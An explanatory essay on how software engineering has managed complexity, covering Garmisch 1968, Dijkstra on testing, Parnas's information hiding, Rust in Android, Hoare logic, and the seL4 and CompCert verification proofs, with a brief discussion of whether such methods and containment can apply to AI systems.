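# Managing complexity in computing, and whether formal verification can extend to AI systems

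## Why large programs outgrow human understanding, and what verification means

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a stated specification in every case that the model of the system covers. Programmers have long used it alongside abstraction, which hides the inside of a component behind a simpler description so that nobody has to hold a whole program in mind. Modules and types are common forms of abstraction. People developed both methods for software they write line by line, with some idea of what each line is for. In modern AI systems, a training process sets billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what those numbers do just by reading them. Researchers disagree about how far the older methods can apply to such systems.

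### The Garmisch conference

In October 1968, NATO's science committee brought more than fifty manufacturers, users and teachers of software from eleven countries to Garmisch, Germany. The organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" to be provocative, because it implied that programming still lacked the theory and discipline of the established branches of engineering. Naur and Randell (1969) compiled the conference report, *Software Engineering*, largely from the participants' own words, including their disagreements.

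Much of the talk concerned OS/360, the operating system that IBM wrote for its System/360 computers. Edward David of Bell Laboratories, citing IBM's head, T. J. Watson, said it had cost over 50 million dollars a year during preparation and taken at least 5,000 man-years of work. An early release, from 1966, already had 1,043 modules and close to 400,000 statements. David also said that estimates of effort tended to be low by a factor of 2.5 to 4 for projects involving new concepts, but were often within 10 to 30 percent of the actual effort for work similar to earlier projects. Another participant, Kinslow, blamed the novelty. He said he had never seen an engineer build a bridge of unprecedented span, from brand new materials, for a kind of traffic nobody had seen before, and he thought OS/360 was that kind of project.

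John Buxton said that putting more than twenty programmers on a project was usually disastrous. Alan Perlis answered that the subject would die if it kept to small groups, and that people had to learn to build systems with hundreds or thousands of programmers. Yet he estimated that one person can communicate comfortably with only about five colleagues on a project. So a large system has to be built by people who each understand a small part of it.

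David also complained that no theory let anyone calculate limits on the size, performance or complexity of software, and that in many cases there was no way even to specify with logical precision what a program should do. That matters for verification because nobody can prove a program correct against a description too loose to rule out any behavior.

At Garmisch, Kolence objected that the word "crisis" was emotional, since sort routines and payroll programs worked well enough and only the large systems were in difficulty. Ross replied that sound arms and legs are little comfort during a heart attack. The historian Hellige (2006), in *Software Engineering Approaches*, goes further than Kolence and holds that the organisers greatly exaggerated the crisis while offering recipes for solving it. That may well be a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but it does less to undermine the narrower claim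 that large and novel systems were in trouble. That claim has aged rather well. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Randell credits the packaged-software industry with great success but finds that some large one-off systems still suffer from problems much like those of 1968.

### Why testing cannot settle correctness

*Notes on Structured Programming*, by the computer scientist Dijkstra (1969), shows how little running a program can establish about whether it works. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers (whole numbers of 27 binary digits). There are 2^54 such pairs, and each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

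Machines have become much faster since then. At a billion tests a second, Dijkstra's multiplier would take about seven months. But the numbers have become wider too. A function of two 32-bit numbers, an ordinary size for an integer, has 2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19:

2^64 ÷ 10^9 tests per second ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years

At the same rate, testing every input to a function of one 32-bit number takes about four seconds, and testing every input to a function of two 64-bit numbers takes around 10^22 years. A thousand machines could cut the 585 years to seven months, but every additional bit of input doubles the time, and real programs take in far more than two numbers.

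At a second NATO conference, in Rome in 1969, Dijkstra concluded, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Taken literally, this is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can rule out bugs in a function with a finite set of inputs by trying all of them. Dijkstra's own argument was more careful. He said that anyone who treats a mechanism as a black box can test only a negligible fraction of the cases, so a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the mechanism's internal structure.

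Perlis was not persuaded. At Rome he argued that much of a program's complexity is spurious, and that the right test cases, properly studied, would exhaust the problem. Peter Lucas of IBM's Vienna laboratory offered a counterexample. His group had tried to prove that one of IBM's compilers (programs that translate other programs into machine instructions) allocated storage correctly, and the attempt exposed an error that both the compiler's writers and the product tests had missed. To rely on a handful of test cases, a programmer would also have to prove that they represent all the rest. Tony Hoare described the role of testing similarly, as a way to establish the starting propositions of an inductive proof.

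Scale makes all this worse. Dijkstra observed that if each component of a program is correct with probability p, then a program of N components is correct with a probability of something like

P = p^N

Even if each of the 1,043 modules in that early OS/360 had a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, independently of the others, the whole system would have only about a 35 percent chance of being correct. At 99 percent per module, the chance drops to about one in 36,000. Statistical testing can estimate how often a program fails in use, which is valuable, but whether the program can fail is a different question.

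### Specification, proof and trust

A small everyday program can show what verification involves. Someone looking up a name in a printed telephone directory opens it near the middle, sees which half must hold the name, and repeats the process on that half. A program that does this, called binary search, keeps two markers, l and r, at the ends of the section still being searched and looks at the entry halfway between them, at position m = (l + r) / 2. It can search a billion entries in about thirty looks.

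A **specification** is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For binary search, it might be: "Given a list in ascending order and a value x, return a position where x stands, or report 'absent' if and only if x is nowhere in the list." Without "only if", a program that always reports "absent" would pass. Without "in ascending order", binary search could not meet the specification, because the half it discards might contain x. The specification defines the correct result but not the method for finding it. Feldman made the same distinction at Rome with square roots: "the X such that X × X = Z" describes the answer completely without giving a way to compute it.

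The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step as the program runs. Here the invariant is that if x is anywhere in the list, it lies between l and r. This is true at the start, when l and r enclose the whole list. Each step keeps it true because the list is in order and the discarded half contains only values that are too small or too large. The stretch between l and r also gets shorter at every step, so the program must eventually stop, either at x or with nothing left to search. This short argument covers ordered lists of every length.

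In *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a binary search program correct and then tested it, but the Google engineer Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it still had a bug. Academia Sinica's *a survey of binary search* explains that the sum l + r can overflow in a very large list. A signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If l is 1.2 billion and r is 1.3 billion, their sum passes that limit and, in a language such as Java, wraps round to a negative number, so the program looks for an entry at a position that does not exist. Computing the midpoint as m = l + (r − l) / 2 avoids the overflow.

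Programmers have argued over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type. The reasoning above is correct for mathematical integers, which have no largest member, but fails for machine integers, which do. The definition of formal verification therefore includes the clause about the cases that the model covers. Had the model included 32-bit arithmetic, the proof would have got stuck at the line that computes m. Galler remarked at Rome, about mathematics generally, that the place where a proof sticks is very often where the counterexample comes from.

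A verifier is **sound** if everything it reports as proved is true of the model. A sound verifier may fail to verify a correct program, but it never passes a program that is wrong in the model. A verifier whose model has unlimited integers could therefore be sound and still pass the version with the overflow.

The **trusted base** is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean anything: the program that checks the proof, the model of the hardware, and the specification itself. It can be small, but it is never empty. seL4 is an operating-system kernel (the innermost layer, which has full control of the machine) with a machine-checked proof. Its engineers warn that formal proofs establish exactly what someone stated, which may not be what they meant or wanted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that the proof assumes the hardware works as advertised and leaves out about 1,200 lines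 of startup code.

The gap between model and reality is larger for software that acts on the physical world. Michael Jackson observes in *Software Engineering and Formal Methods* (Hinchey, Jackson, Cousot and colleagues, 2008) that a computer always behaves as if its designers' model of the world were valid, and that the system fails in some way when the world departs from the model. Designers can weaken the model to tolerate more departures, but they cannot list every departure because people and physical things have no fixed set of possible behaviours.

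### Systems that nobody writes line by line

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, and passes them through layers of units. A typical unit multiplies each input by a number, adds up the products and replaces a negative result with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The w's and the b are the weights, and a large network has many billions of them. Programmers write the arithmetic, and a training program sets the weights, which start out random. The program feeds in an example, measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with more examples, an enormous number of times. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from weights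 set by training rather than from rules that a person wrote.

A language model is a neural network trained on text. It takes in the text so far, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Developers usually train it further, on human judgements of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, to make it useful as an assistant. To produce a reply, an ordinary program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

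The program draws tokens at random mostly because always taking the most likely one tends to produce flat, repetitive text, and because random draws give several different attempts at a hard problem, from which a user can keep the best. As a result, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so a good answer today is weak evidence that tomorrow's will be good. Operators can switch the randomness off, but this doesn't reduce the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, vastly more than 2^64.

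An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. A surrounding program runs each command the model produces, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next command. Unlike a chatbot, which only puts text on a screen, an agent might delete a folder by mistake. This is why there is interest in containment, which means limiting what an AI system can reach or change through technical controls outside the model. For example, an operator might run an agent on a machine with no network connection and let it write to only one folder. The software that enforces those limits is ordinary software written by people, and its specification ("nothing in here writes outside this folder") is the kind that can be used in a proof.

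The model inside differs in its cognitive complexity, meaning the complexity of a system that has learned to do open-ended reasoning. Programmers also use "cognitive complexity" for a readability score, which estimates how hard source code is for a person to follow by counting things like nested branches. That score has little to do with the model's complexity. The code that runs a large language model can be short and score very well, because almost everything that makes the model hard to understand is in its weights, which the score doesn't cover.

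One question is whether the old methods work on learned systems at all. The answer may well differ between a trained network, the boundary around it and the effects of its actions in the world, where Jackson's difficulty about models applies in full. Another question is whether capability may grow faster than the rigour of containment. Naur and Randell record that Stanley Gill raised a version of this worry at the Garmisch conference. He said that those in charge of large projects should not make demands on software far beyond the state of the technology unless they can tolerate the very considerable risks. The corresponding claim about AI is that raising capability without equal rigour in containment is unsafe. The strength of that claim depends a good deal on how rigorous containment can be.

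## How abstraction limits what one person must understand

The early release of OS/360 had 1,043 modules, and in principle any of them could have affected any other. A program of n parts has

n(n − 1) / 2

possible pairs of parts, which comes to 543,403 for OS/360. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Nobody can examine half a million relationships, so programmers need a way to rule most of them out without looking.

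Abstraction limits what one person must understand through interfaces, the parts of each component's description that other components may rely on. Suppose a system has 1,000 modules, which form 499,500 pairs that could interact. If the modules are divided into 50 groups of 20, and each group deals with the rest only through a single interface, there are 190 pairs inside each group, or 9,500 altogether, plus 1,225 pairs of groups. The total is now 10,725, about 2 percent of what it was. A programmer in one group has 190 pairs and 49 outside interfaces to think about.

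That saving holds only if the groups affect each other solely through their interfaces. It also depends on how much passes through each interface, but the formula counts a single number and a forty-page table layout as one connection each. Much of the work on abstraction since the 1960s has gone into narrowing the connections and getting compilers to enforce those limits. All of this work depends on someone having drawn the boundaries, and nobody draws them inside a trained neural network.

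### Structured control flow

A "go to" statement makes the computer jump to another line of the program, possibly a distant one. In *A Case against the GO TO Statement* (1968), Dijkstra argued that people are good at grasping fixed relationships and bad at picturing processes that unfold over time. A programmer writes a fixed text, but the process it produces has to be correct, so a reader should be able to tell easily from the text how far the process has got.

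Suppose a program stops partway through. If it runs straight down the page, the current line is enough to mark the place. If it calls procedures (named blocks of code), the reader also needs to know which calls are still in progress, and if it has loops, how many times each has repeated. Dijkstra described these markers as coordinates. With unrestricted jumps, often the only coordinate left is the number of steps since the start, which identifies the place but is almost useless to the reader.

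The coordinates matter because a variable's meaning depends on them. Dijkstra's example is a program that counts people entering a room by adding 1 to n after each arrival. Between an arrival and the addition, n is one too low. The statement "n equals the number of people in the room" is therefore true at some points and false at others, and anyone using it as an invariant must be able to say where it holds.

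Dijkstra credited Jacopini with an apparent proof that programs never strictly need jumps, but warned that mechanically removing them from a tangled program would not make it clearer. Wulf's *A Case Against the GOTO* was more lenient, arguing that some jumps do no harm and that the good ones fall into a few cases that a language can provide for with special constructs. Languages have mostly taken this approach, for example with statements for leaving a loop early.

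Dijkstra also wanted programs built in layers, with each layer understood "all by itself" (quoted in Wordyard, 2006). Someone reading a layer assumes a machine that can carry out the operations it uses, and the layer below has to behave like that machine.

### Parnas's keyword index

A programmer who writes good control flow must still decide where to divide a large program. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, addressed this question by dividing one small program in two ways.

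The program makes a keyword index, which lets people find a title under any of its words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, then prints all the versions in alphabetical order. "Notes on structured programming" also appears as "on structured programming Notes", "programming Notes on structured" and "structured programming Notes on".

The conventional design follows a flowchart, with one module for each step. An input module packs the text into memory, four characters to a machine word, and records where each line starts. A shift module makes a table of the rotated lines, an alphabetizer sorts the table, and an output module prints the result. A master control module runs the others in turn. Each module is simple, but the modules share tables, so their code depends on how those tables are laid out.

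Parnas's alternative starts with a list of decisions that are likely to change and hides each one inside a module, a principle he called information hiding. A line-storage module holds the text, and other modules can access it only by calling functions. For example, CHAR(r, w, c) returns character c of word w in line r. A shift module offers similar functions for the rotated lines, and its users cannot tell whether it stores those lines or computes them on demand. The other four modules are an alphabetizer, input, output and master control.

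Parnas then considered five likely changes. The numbers of modules that each would affect are:

| Change | Flowchart design | Information hiding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input format | 1 | 1 |
| Stop keeping all lines in memory | 5 | 1 |
| Pack characters differently | 5 | 1 |
| Store rotated lines instead of an index to them | 3 | 1 |
| Spread out the sorting instead of doing it all at once | at least 2 | 1 |
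| Total | at least 16 | 5 |

The flowchart design does worse because its connections carry so much detail, even though the pair formula gives its five modules only 10 possible pairs, compared with 15 for the other design's six modules.

This comparison is an illustration more than a measurement. Parnas chose the changes himself, and he said it was a "subjective judgment" that the information-hiding design was easier to understand. He also noted that the two designs could produce identical running programs, so the benefit is entirely for the people who read and change the code. Calling a function for every character made the information-hiding design slower. Parnas suggested having a tool insert the function's code at the point of the call, which compilers now do routinely.

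He also found a mistake in his own design. The shift module's interface specified a particular order for the rotated lines, which no other module needed. This ruled out a version that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start, making the alphabetizer unnecessary.

### Abstract types, static types and tables

Parnas's design relied on programmers not to bypass the interface. In 1974 Barbara Liskov and Stephen Zilles proposed making the programming language enforce this restriction. In their scheme, an abstract data type is a kind of value that other code can use only through a fixed set of operations, and the compiler rejects any attempt to access its stored representation directly.

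For example, suppose the only operations on an ordered list are to create an empty list, insert an item, delete an item and look one up. If the list starts in order and every operation keeps it in order, it is always in order, even in a program with millions of lines that use it. Binary search depends on this property. To check it, a reader has to examine four operations instead of every line that handles a list.

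Static types let a compiler check simpler properties throughout a program. In the ML family of languages, which Robin Milner and colleagues began at Edinburgh in the 1970s, the compiler works out the type of each expression, such as a number, a piece of text or a list of numbers. It rejects the program if an expression's type doesn't match how it is used. Milner proved that a program that passes will never, for instance, try to add a number to a piece of text. Type checking is a modest form of formal verification, with the types as the specification, because it covers every run of the program rather than the single run a test covers.

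A reader can learn a lot about a function from its type, without reading its code. For example, a function that reverses a list can have the type "list of A to list of A, for any A". A function with this type cannot create new elements, so everything in the list it returns must have come from the list it received. But a function that always returns an empty list can have the same type, so the type leaves much of the function's behavior unspecified. The type checker will also reject some programs that would have run correctly.

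In 1970, Edgar Codd of IBM proposed the relational model, which lets programmers use stored data without knowing how it is arranged. In many databases at the time, programs followed links from record to record, so rearranging the links could break the programs. Codd's model presents data as tables. A program specifies which rows to retrieve, such as all unpaid orders from customers in Leeds, and the database software works out how to find them. The database's operators can add an index or move the data without anyone having to rewrite the program.

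### Memory safety in Android

In C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for a value, or keep using memory after releasing it. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to take control of a device. Any line that handles memory could be at fault, so a reader cannot rule out these errors by studying one module.

The language Rust narrows the search. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use the memory after its owner has released it. Sarnacki (2026) explains in *Memory Safety Absolutists* that this sometimes means rejecting a safe program. Programmers can mark a block of code "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, but they must then make sure the block is safe themselves.

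Android gives some idea of how much this helps. Around 2019 its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code but left most of the old C and C++ in place. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) put memory-safety flaws at 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported a share below 20 percent for 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 (The Hacker News, 2025) to a projected 36 in 2024, so the share did not fall simply because other flaws multiplied.

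It may seem odd that the count fell so quickly when most of the old code was still there. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. If a flaw lasts λ years on average and lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the fraction left after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, about 13.5 percent remain after five years, so new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Google got a factor of 3.4 using lifetimes from a wider study of open-source software. Either way, a team gets most of the benefit by changing how it writes new code.

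Vander Stoep also reported that Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had one known potential memory-safety vulnerability, which the team fixed before release. That is 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's historical C and C++ code.

One flaw is weak evidence for a rate. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a count of one is compatible with an expected count of up to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still some 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, people would have found only about a third of those in one-year-old code, which might account for a factor of three in the roughly thousandfold difference. Nobody assigned components to languages at random, and Google was also improving its older code over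 the same period. The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

About 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the historical rate for C and C++, those lines alone would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. The actual number is low, which Vander Stoep suggests may be partly because these blocks receive extra scrutiny and keep most of Rust's checks on.

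The safer code did not seem to slow developers down. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers and found that Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes. Developers had to reverse medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

Old code can still cause serious trouble. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), the worst flaw in Android's November 2026 security bulletin was a memory error in a C++ file with a 2017 copyright notice. Replacing old code is sometimes worthwhile. Phoronix's *Google's C Binder Driver Removed With Rust Binder Ready* reports that Linux has dropped the C driver that Android programs use to communicate, in favour of a Rust version.

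### When the hidden details matter

An abstraction leaks when the details behind it affect people who were supposed to be able to ignore them. In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky proposed a "law" that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree. The overflow in binary search was a leak in the integer type. Databases leak through differences in speed. One request may take a millisecond and another request for the same rows an hour, and to find out why, a programmer has to learn about the indexes that Codd's model was meant to hide.

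Rust's abstractions can also leak. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers using an AI-powered scanner found memory-safety flaws in the library that comes with the language. In some cases, a program with no unsafe blocks of its own could trigger undefined behaviour, meaning that the language does not guarantee what happens next. The library has unsafe code beneath its safe interfaces, and some of that code relied on conditions that were not guaranteed, such as other code not aborting partway through an operation or a user's own routines being correct.

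Such flaws belong to the trusted base of every program that uses the affected code. The abstraction is still useful, because experts can concentrate on a relatively small body of unsafe code and one repair helps everyone who installs it. But an ordinary Rust programmer is unlikely to spot the problem, because the abstraction lets them use that code without reading it.

### Complexity that remains

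Even a perfect abstraction can remove only some kinds of difficulty. Fred Brooks's 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet" distinguished essential complexity, which comes from the problem, from accidental complexity, which comes from the tools and methods used to solve it. A payroll program has to follow the tax rules whatever language it is written in, but some languages manage memory automatically, so the programmer doesn't have to. Dijkstra had made a similar distinction in *Structured programming* between "intrinsically large" programs and ones that had "exploded" for reasons such as inadequate equipment.

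Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. The arithmetic for productivity is simple. If a fraction a of the work is accidental, removing all of it speeds the work up by at most

1 / (1 − a)

If half the work is accidental, removing that half can at most double productivity. A tenfold gain would require at least 90 percent of the work to be accidental, and Brooks doubted that so much accidental work was left.

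Parnas thought a good programmer would need a week or two to write the keyword index, which today takes a few lines and a standard library. That gain is consistent with what Brooks predicted, because it took decades and many separate developments. Someone still has to decide whether the index should list titles under "on" and "the", because the right choice depends on who will use it.

*Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* raises a different objection. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points in about ten minutes, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The article attributes this "Flash Crash" to interactions between trading programs, set off by an urgent sale of $4.1 billion in futures, rather than to a software bug. Rival firms owned the programs and could change them without telling each other. The article calls this arrangement a coalition of systems.

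It distinguishes two sources of difficulty. Epistemic complexity arises when a system has too many parts for people to understand in practice, though they could in principle. Software engineering has become good at reducing this kind of complexity. Inherent complexity arises when the relationships between the parts keep changing with use and circumstances, so engineers can't work them out in advance.

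The usual approach of dividing a system into parts and then combining them is a form of reductionism. The article argues that this approach assumes an owner who controls the whole system, decisions made on technical grounds, and a clearly defined and bounded problem, and that these assumptions never hold for coalitions. It also cites an abandoned British project to automate health records that cost an estimated $5 billion to $10 billion. This is weaker evidence about coalitions, because it was a government-funded project and not a loose collection of rivals.

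The Flash Crash shows that a system can go badly wrong even when every component works as its owner intended, but controls on the components can still help. According to the American regulators' report, prices began to recover shortly after an automatic five-second halt in futures trading. The halt worked without anyone having to predict what all the trading programs would do.

The article also concedes that modern software is much larger, more complex and more reliable than the systems of the 1970s and 1980s. This supports the main reply to the critics, that each abstraction has let people build larger systems than they could before. Parnas thought flowcharts were adequate for programs of about 5,000 to 10,000 instructions, and Android now has about 5 million lines of Rust alone. People have used much of this gain to build more ambitious systems, so the largest projects are still hard to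 build. Conjecture, an AI company, cites this history in its argument about how to control AI.

The argument that abstraction limits what one person must understand is convincing about what people can build, but less so about what they can vouch for, since a programmer can rely on an interface for years without anyone having shown that the code behind it works as specified.

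## How programs are proved correct with a proof assistant

Proving that code works as specified requires deriving a statement about its results from the program's text. The standard rules for doing so date from 1969, when Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* gave axioms for a small programming language, much as Euclid had for geometry. Hoare adapted a method Robert Floyd had devised for flowcharts, and Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing.

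### Hoare's rules

The basic statement in Hoare's system, which programmers now call a Hoare triple, has the form

{P} C {Q}

In the triple {P} C {Q}, C is a piece of program, P (the precondition) is a statement about the variables before C runs, and Q (the postcondition) is a statement about them afterwards. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. The sign ":=" assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left, so {n = 4} n := n + 1 {n = 5} is a true triple.

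Each kind of instruction has its own rule. The rule for assignment works backwards. For Q to be true after "x := f", Q with every x replaced by f must be true before it. For example, if n = 5 must be true after n := n + 1, then n + 1 = 5 must be true before it, so n must be 4. When one instruction follows another, the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second. Another rule allows ordinary logic between the steps, so anything that implies a precondition P can replace P.

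Loops are harder, because the number of repetitions usually depends on the input. Hoare's rule relies on an invariant, I:

If {I and B} C {I}, then {I} while B do C {I and not B}

The loop runs C as long as B is true. If one pass through C keeps I true, then any number of passes will too, including none. When the loop stops, B must be false.

### Division by repeated subtraction

Hoare's example divides x by y, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r, by subtracting y until what is left is smaller than y:

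```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

Dividing 17 by 5 goes like this:

| Passes completed | q | r | q × y + r |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

The last column never changes, which gives the invariant x = q × y + r and r ≥ 0. The specification is that if x ≥ 0 at the start, then x = q × y + r and 0 ≤ r < y at the end.

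The proof first shows that the invariant is true when the loop starts. Working backwards through q := 0 turns the invariant into x = 0 × y + r and r ≥ 0. Working backwards through r := x turns that into x = 0 × y + x and x ≥ 0. The equation is true by arithmetic, and the inequality is the precondition.

Next, one pass through the loop has to preserve the invariant. Working backwards through q := 1 + q and then r := r − y gives

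x = (1 + q) × y + (r − y), and r − y ≥ 0

The equation simplifies to x = q × y + r, which was true before the pass. The inequality is the same as y ≤ r, the condition for entering the loop. So the pass preserves the invariant, and the loop rule applies. When the loop stops, the invariant is still true and y ≤ r is false, so r < y, which is the rest of the specification.

Hoare wrote this out in twelve lines, each justified by an axiom, a rule or an elementary lemma. He assumed that every number was at least zero, so he didn't need to state r ≥ 0 separately.

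The proof doesn't show that the program ever finishes. If y is 0, the loop keeps subtracting 0 and never ends, but the triple is still true because it only covers runs that end. If we require y to be at least 1, we can prove that the program finishes, because r falls by at least 1 on each pass and can't go below zero, so there are at most x passes. Hoare knew about this limitation and pointed out that a program can also fail to finish because it exceeds a limit of the machine, such as its memory. He thought it was probably better to prove only that the result is correct if the program finishes, and to let the machine give a warning if it had to abandon the run.

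He also anticipated the kind of overflow later found in binary search. His axioms for arithmetic hold for the limited range of non-negative numbers in a real machine, and he listed three ways a machine might handle a sum that is too large. It could stop, return the largest number it has, or wrap round to zero. A proof that depends on one of these has to cite it as an assumption, so anyone moving the program to a different machine can see which lines are at risk.

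### Why a small kernel is enough

Twelve lines is a lot of proof for four assignments and a loop, and Hoare called formal proofs "excessively tedious". People make mistakes in tedious work, so a handwritten proof of a long program may be no more reliable than the program. Proof assistants address this by checking every step mechanically.

The user of a proof assistant enters commands called tactics, such as one that starts an induction on the length of a list. The assistant carries out the small steps and displays what remains to be proved. Tactics can be large, complicated programs with bugs of their own, but a design from LCF, Milner's proof assistant, makes those bugs tolerable. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), ML began as the language for writing LCF's tactics.

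LCF treats "theorem" as an abstract data type. Just as other code can change an ordered list only through a fixed set of operations, it can create a theorem only through operations that apply the rules of the logic. A tactic can combine those operations in any way, but ML's type checker rejects any code that tries to create a theorem another way. A faulty tactic can therefore fail to find a proof, but it can't turn a false statement into a theorem. The code that implements the logical rules is called the kernel of the proof assistant (unrelated to the kernel of an operating system).

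Isabelle follows the same design. In Rocq, formerly called Coq, tactics build a complete record of the proof, and a small kernel then checks it. With either program, a reader relying on a 200,000-line proof can skip nearly all of it, but still has to trust the kernel, the definitions and the statement of the final theorem. Who or what wrote the rest doesn't matter, so verification researchers can now use proofs that AI agents write.

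### Refinement and the seL4 kernel

The specification of Hoare's division program fits on one line. An operating-system kernel does hundreds of things, so its specification is a large model. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described the seL4 kernel at three levels of detail and used Isabelle to prove that the three descriptions agree.

The abstract specification describes what the kernel does. For instance, when the processor is free, it allows the kernel to run any thread (a strand of a running program) that is ready, or to idle. The executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype in the language Haskell, describes how the kernel does it. To choose a thread, the kernel searches queues in order of priority and lets threads of equal priority take turns. The C code implements this with pointers and arrays, for speed.

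A detailed system refines a more abstract one if everything it can do is something the abstract one allows. To prove this, the team defined a relation R that pairs each detailed state s with the abstract states σ that it could represent. For every step of the detailed system, they then showed:

If R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is some σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

Whenever the detailed system takes a step, the abstract system can take a matching step that keeps their states in correspondence. If their starting states also correspond, the detailed system can never do anything that the abstract one rules out.

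The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract specification, so the C code refines the abstract specification too. Anyone who proves a Hoare triple about the abstract specification therefore knows that it also holds for the C code, without having to reason about the code's pointers.

The model allows programs running on the kernel to do anything, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes, never dereferences a null pointer, never gets stuck in an infinite loop and can't be compromised by a buffer overflow in a program's request. It assumes that the hardware, startup code, C compiler and assembly code are correct. When Klein and colleagues presented the proof at a conference, they showed a slide with "0 bugs" and an asterisk pointing to the note "conditions apply".

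The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Its proof has about 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for every line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the kernel, estimates that the proof would fill 3,500 printed pages. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects can use and 11 into seL4 itself. Counting only those 11, the proof took five times as much work as the kernel. The team expected the proof of a similar kernel to take only 6 person-years.

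The team spent most of its effort on invariants. It proved more than 150 of them, and had to show that every kernel operation preserved each one. Invariants accounted for 80 percent of the work in the step from the abstract to the executable specification.

Verifying the kernel's C code also uncovered 144 defects, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another type of processor. Many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but plenty could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. In one place, the code tested for the wrong value when checking whether any device needed attention. The comparison somewhat understates what testing can find, since a few student projects are not a serious test campaign. But simple typos also made up a surprisingly large share of the bugs in the executable specification, which the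 team described as relatively well tested.

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved that the kernel's binary code does what the C code requires, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access controls.

### CompCert

Most verified programs have no such proof about their binary code, so a compiler bug could undo everything that someone had proved about the source. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, described a more general remedy: a C compiler, CompCert, with a proof in Coq that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The theorem is

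If Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and "S ⇓ B" means that S runs with behaviour B. The behaviour includes whether the program ends and everything it reads or writes. The theorem does not cover source programs that do something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. It also allows the compiler to report an error instead of producing code. Leroy remarked that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, and he left it to ordinary testing to show that CompCert is useful.

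CompCert compiles a program in 14 passes, each of which makes a small change to it. Leroy's team proved each pass correct separately, matching the steps of the program before and after the change much as the seL4 team did with its specifications. If every pass preserves the program's meaning, the whole chain does too.

The CompCert team left the algorithm for one difficult step unproved. A processor has few registers (very fast storage locations), so the compiler has to decide which values can share one. Two values can't share a register if the program needs both at the same time. Finding a good assignment is hard, and the best methods are awkward to prove correct, but checking an assignment is easy. CompCert therefore uses unproved code to find an assignment and a proved checker to examine it. Compilation stops if the checker finds a conflict, so a bug in the unproved code can keep the compiler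 from working but can't lead to wrong machine code.

The whole development took 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years. About 14 percent of the lines were the compiler's own algorithms and 76 percent were proof, or between five and six lines of proof per line of compiler. That is far less than seL4's 23, although lines in different languages are hard to compare. One likely reason is that Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq's own language, which has no pointers and which Coq can reason about directly. Code compiled by CompCert ran about 12 percent slower than code from GCC at its second optimisation level. By 2018 CompCert had grown to about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

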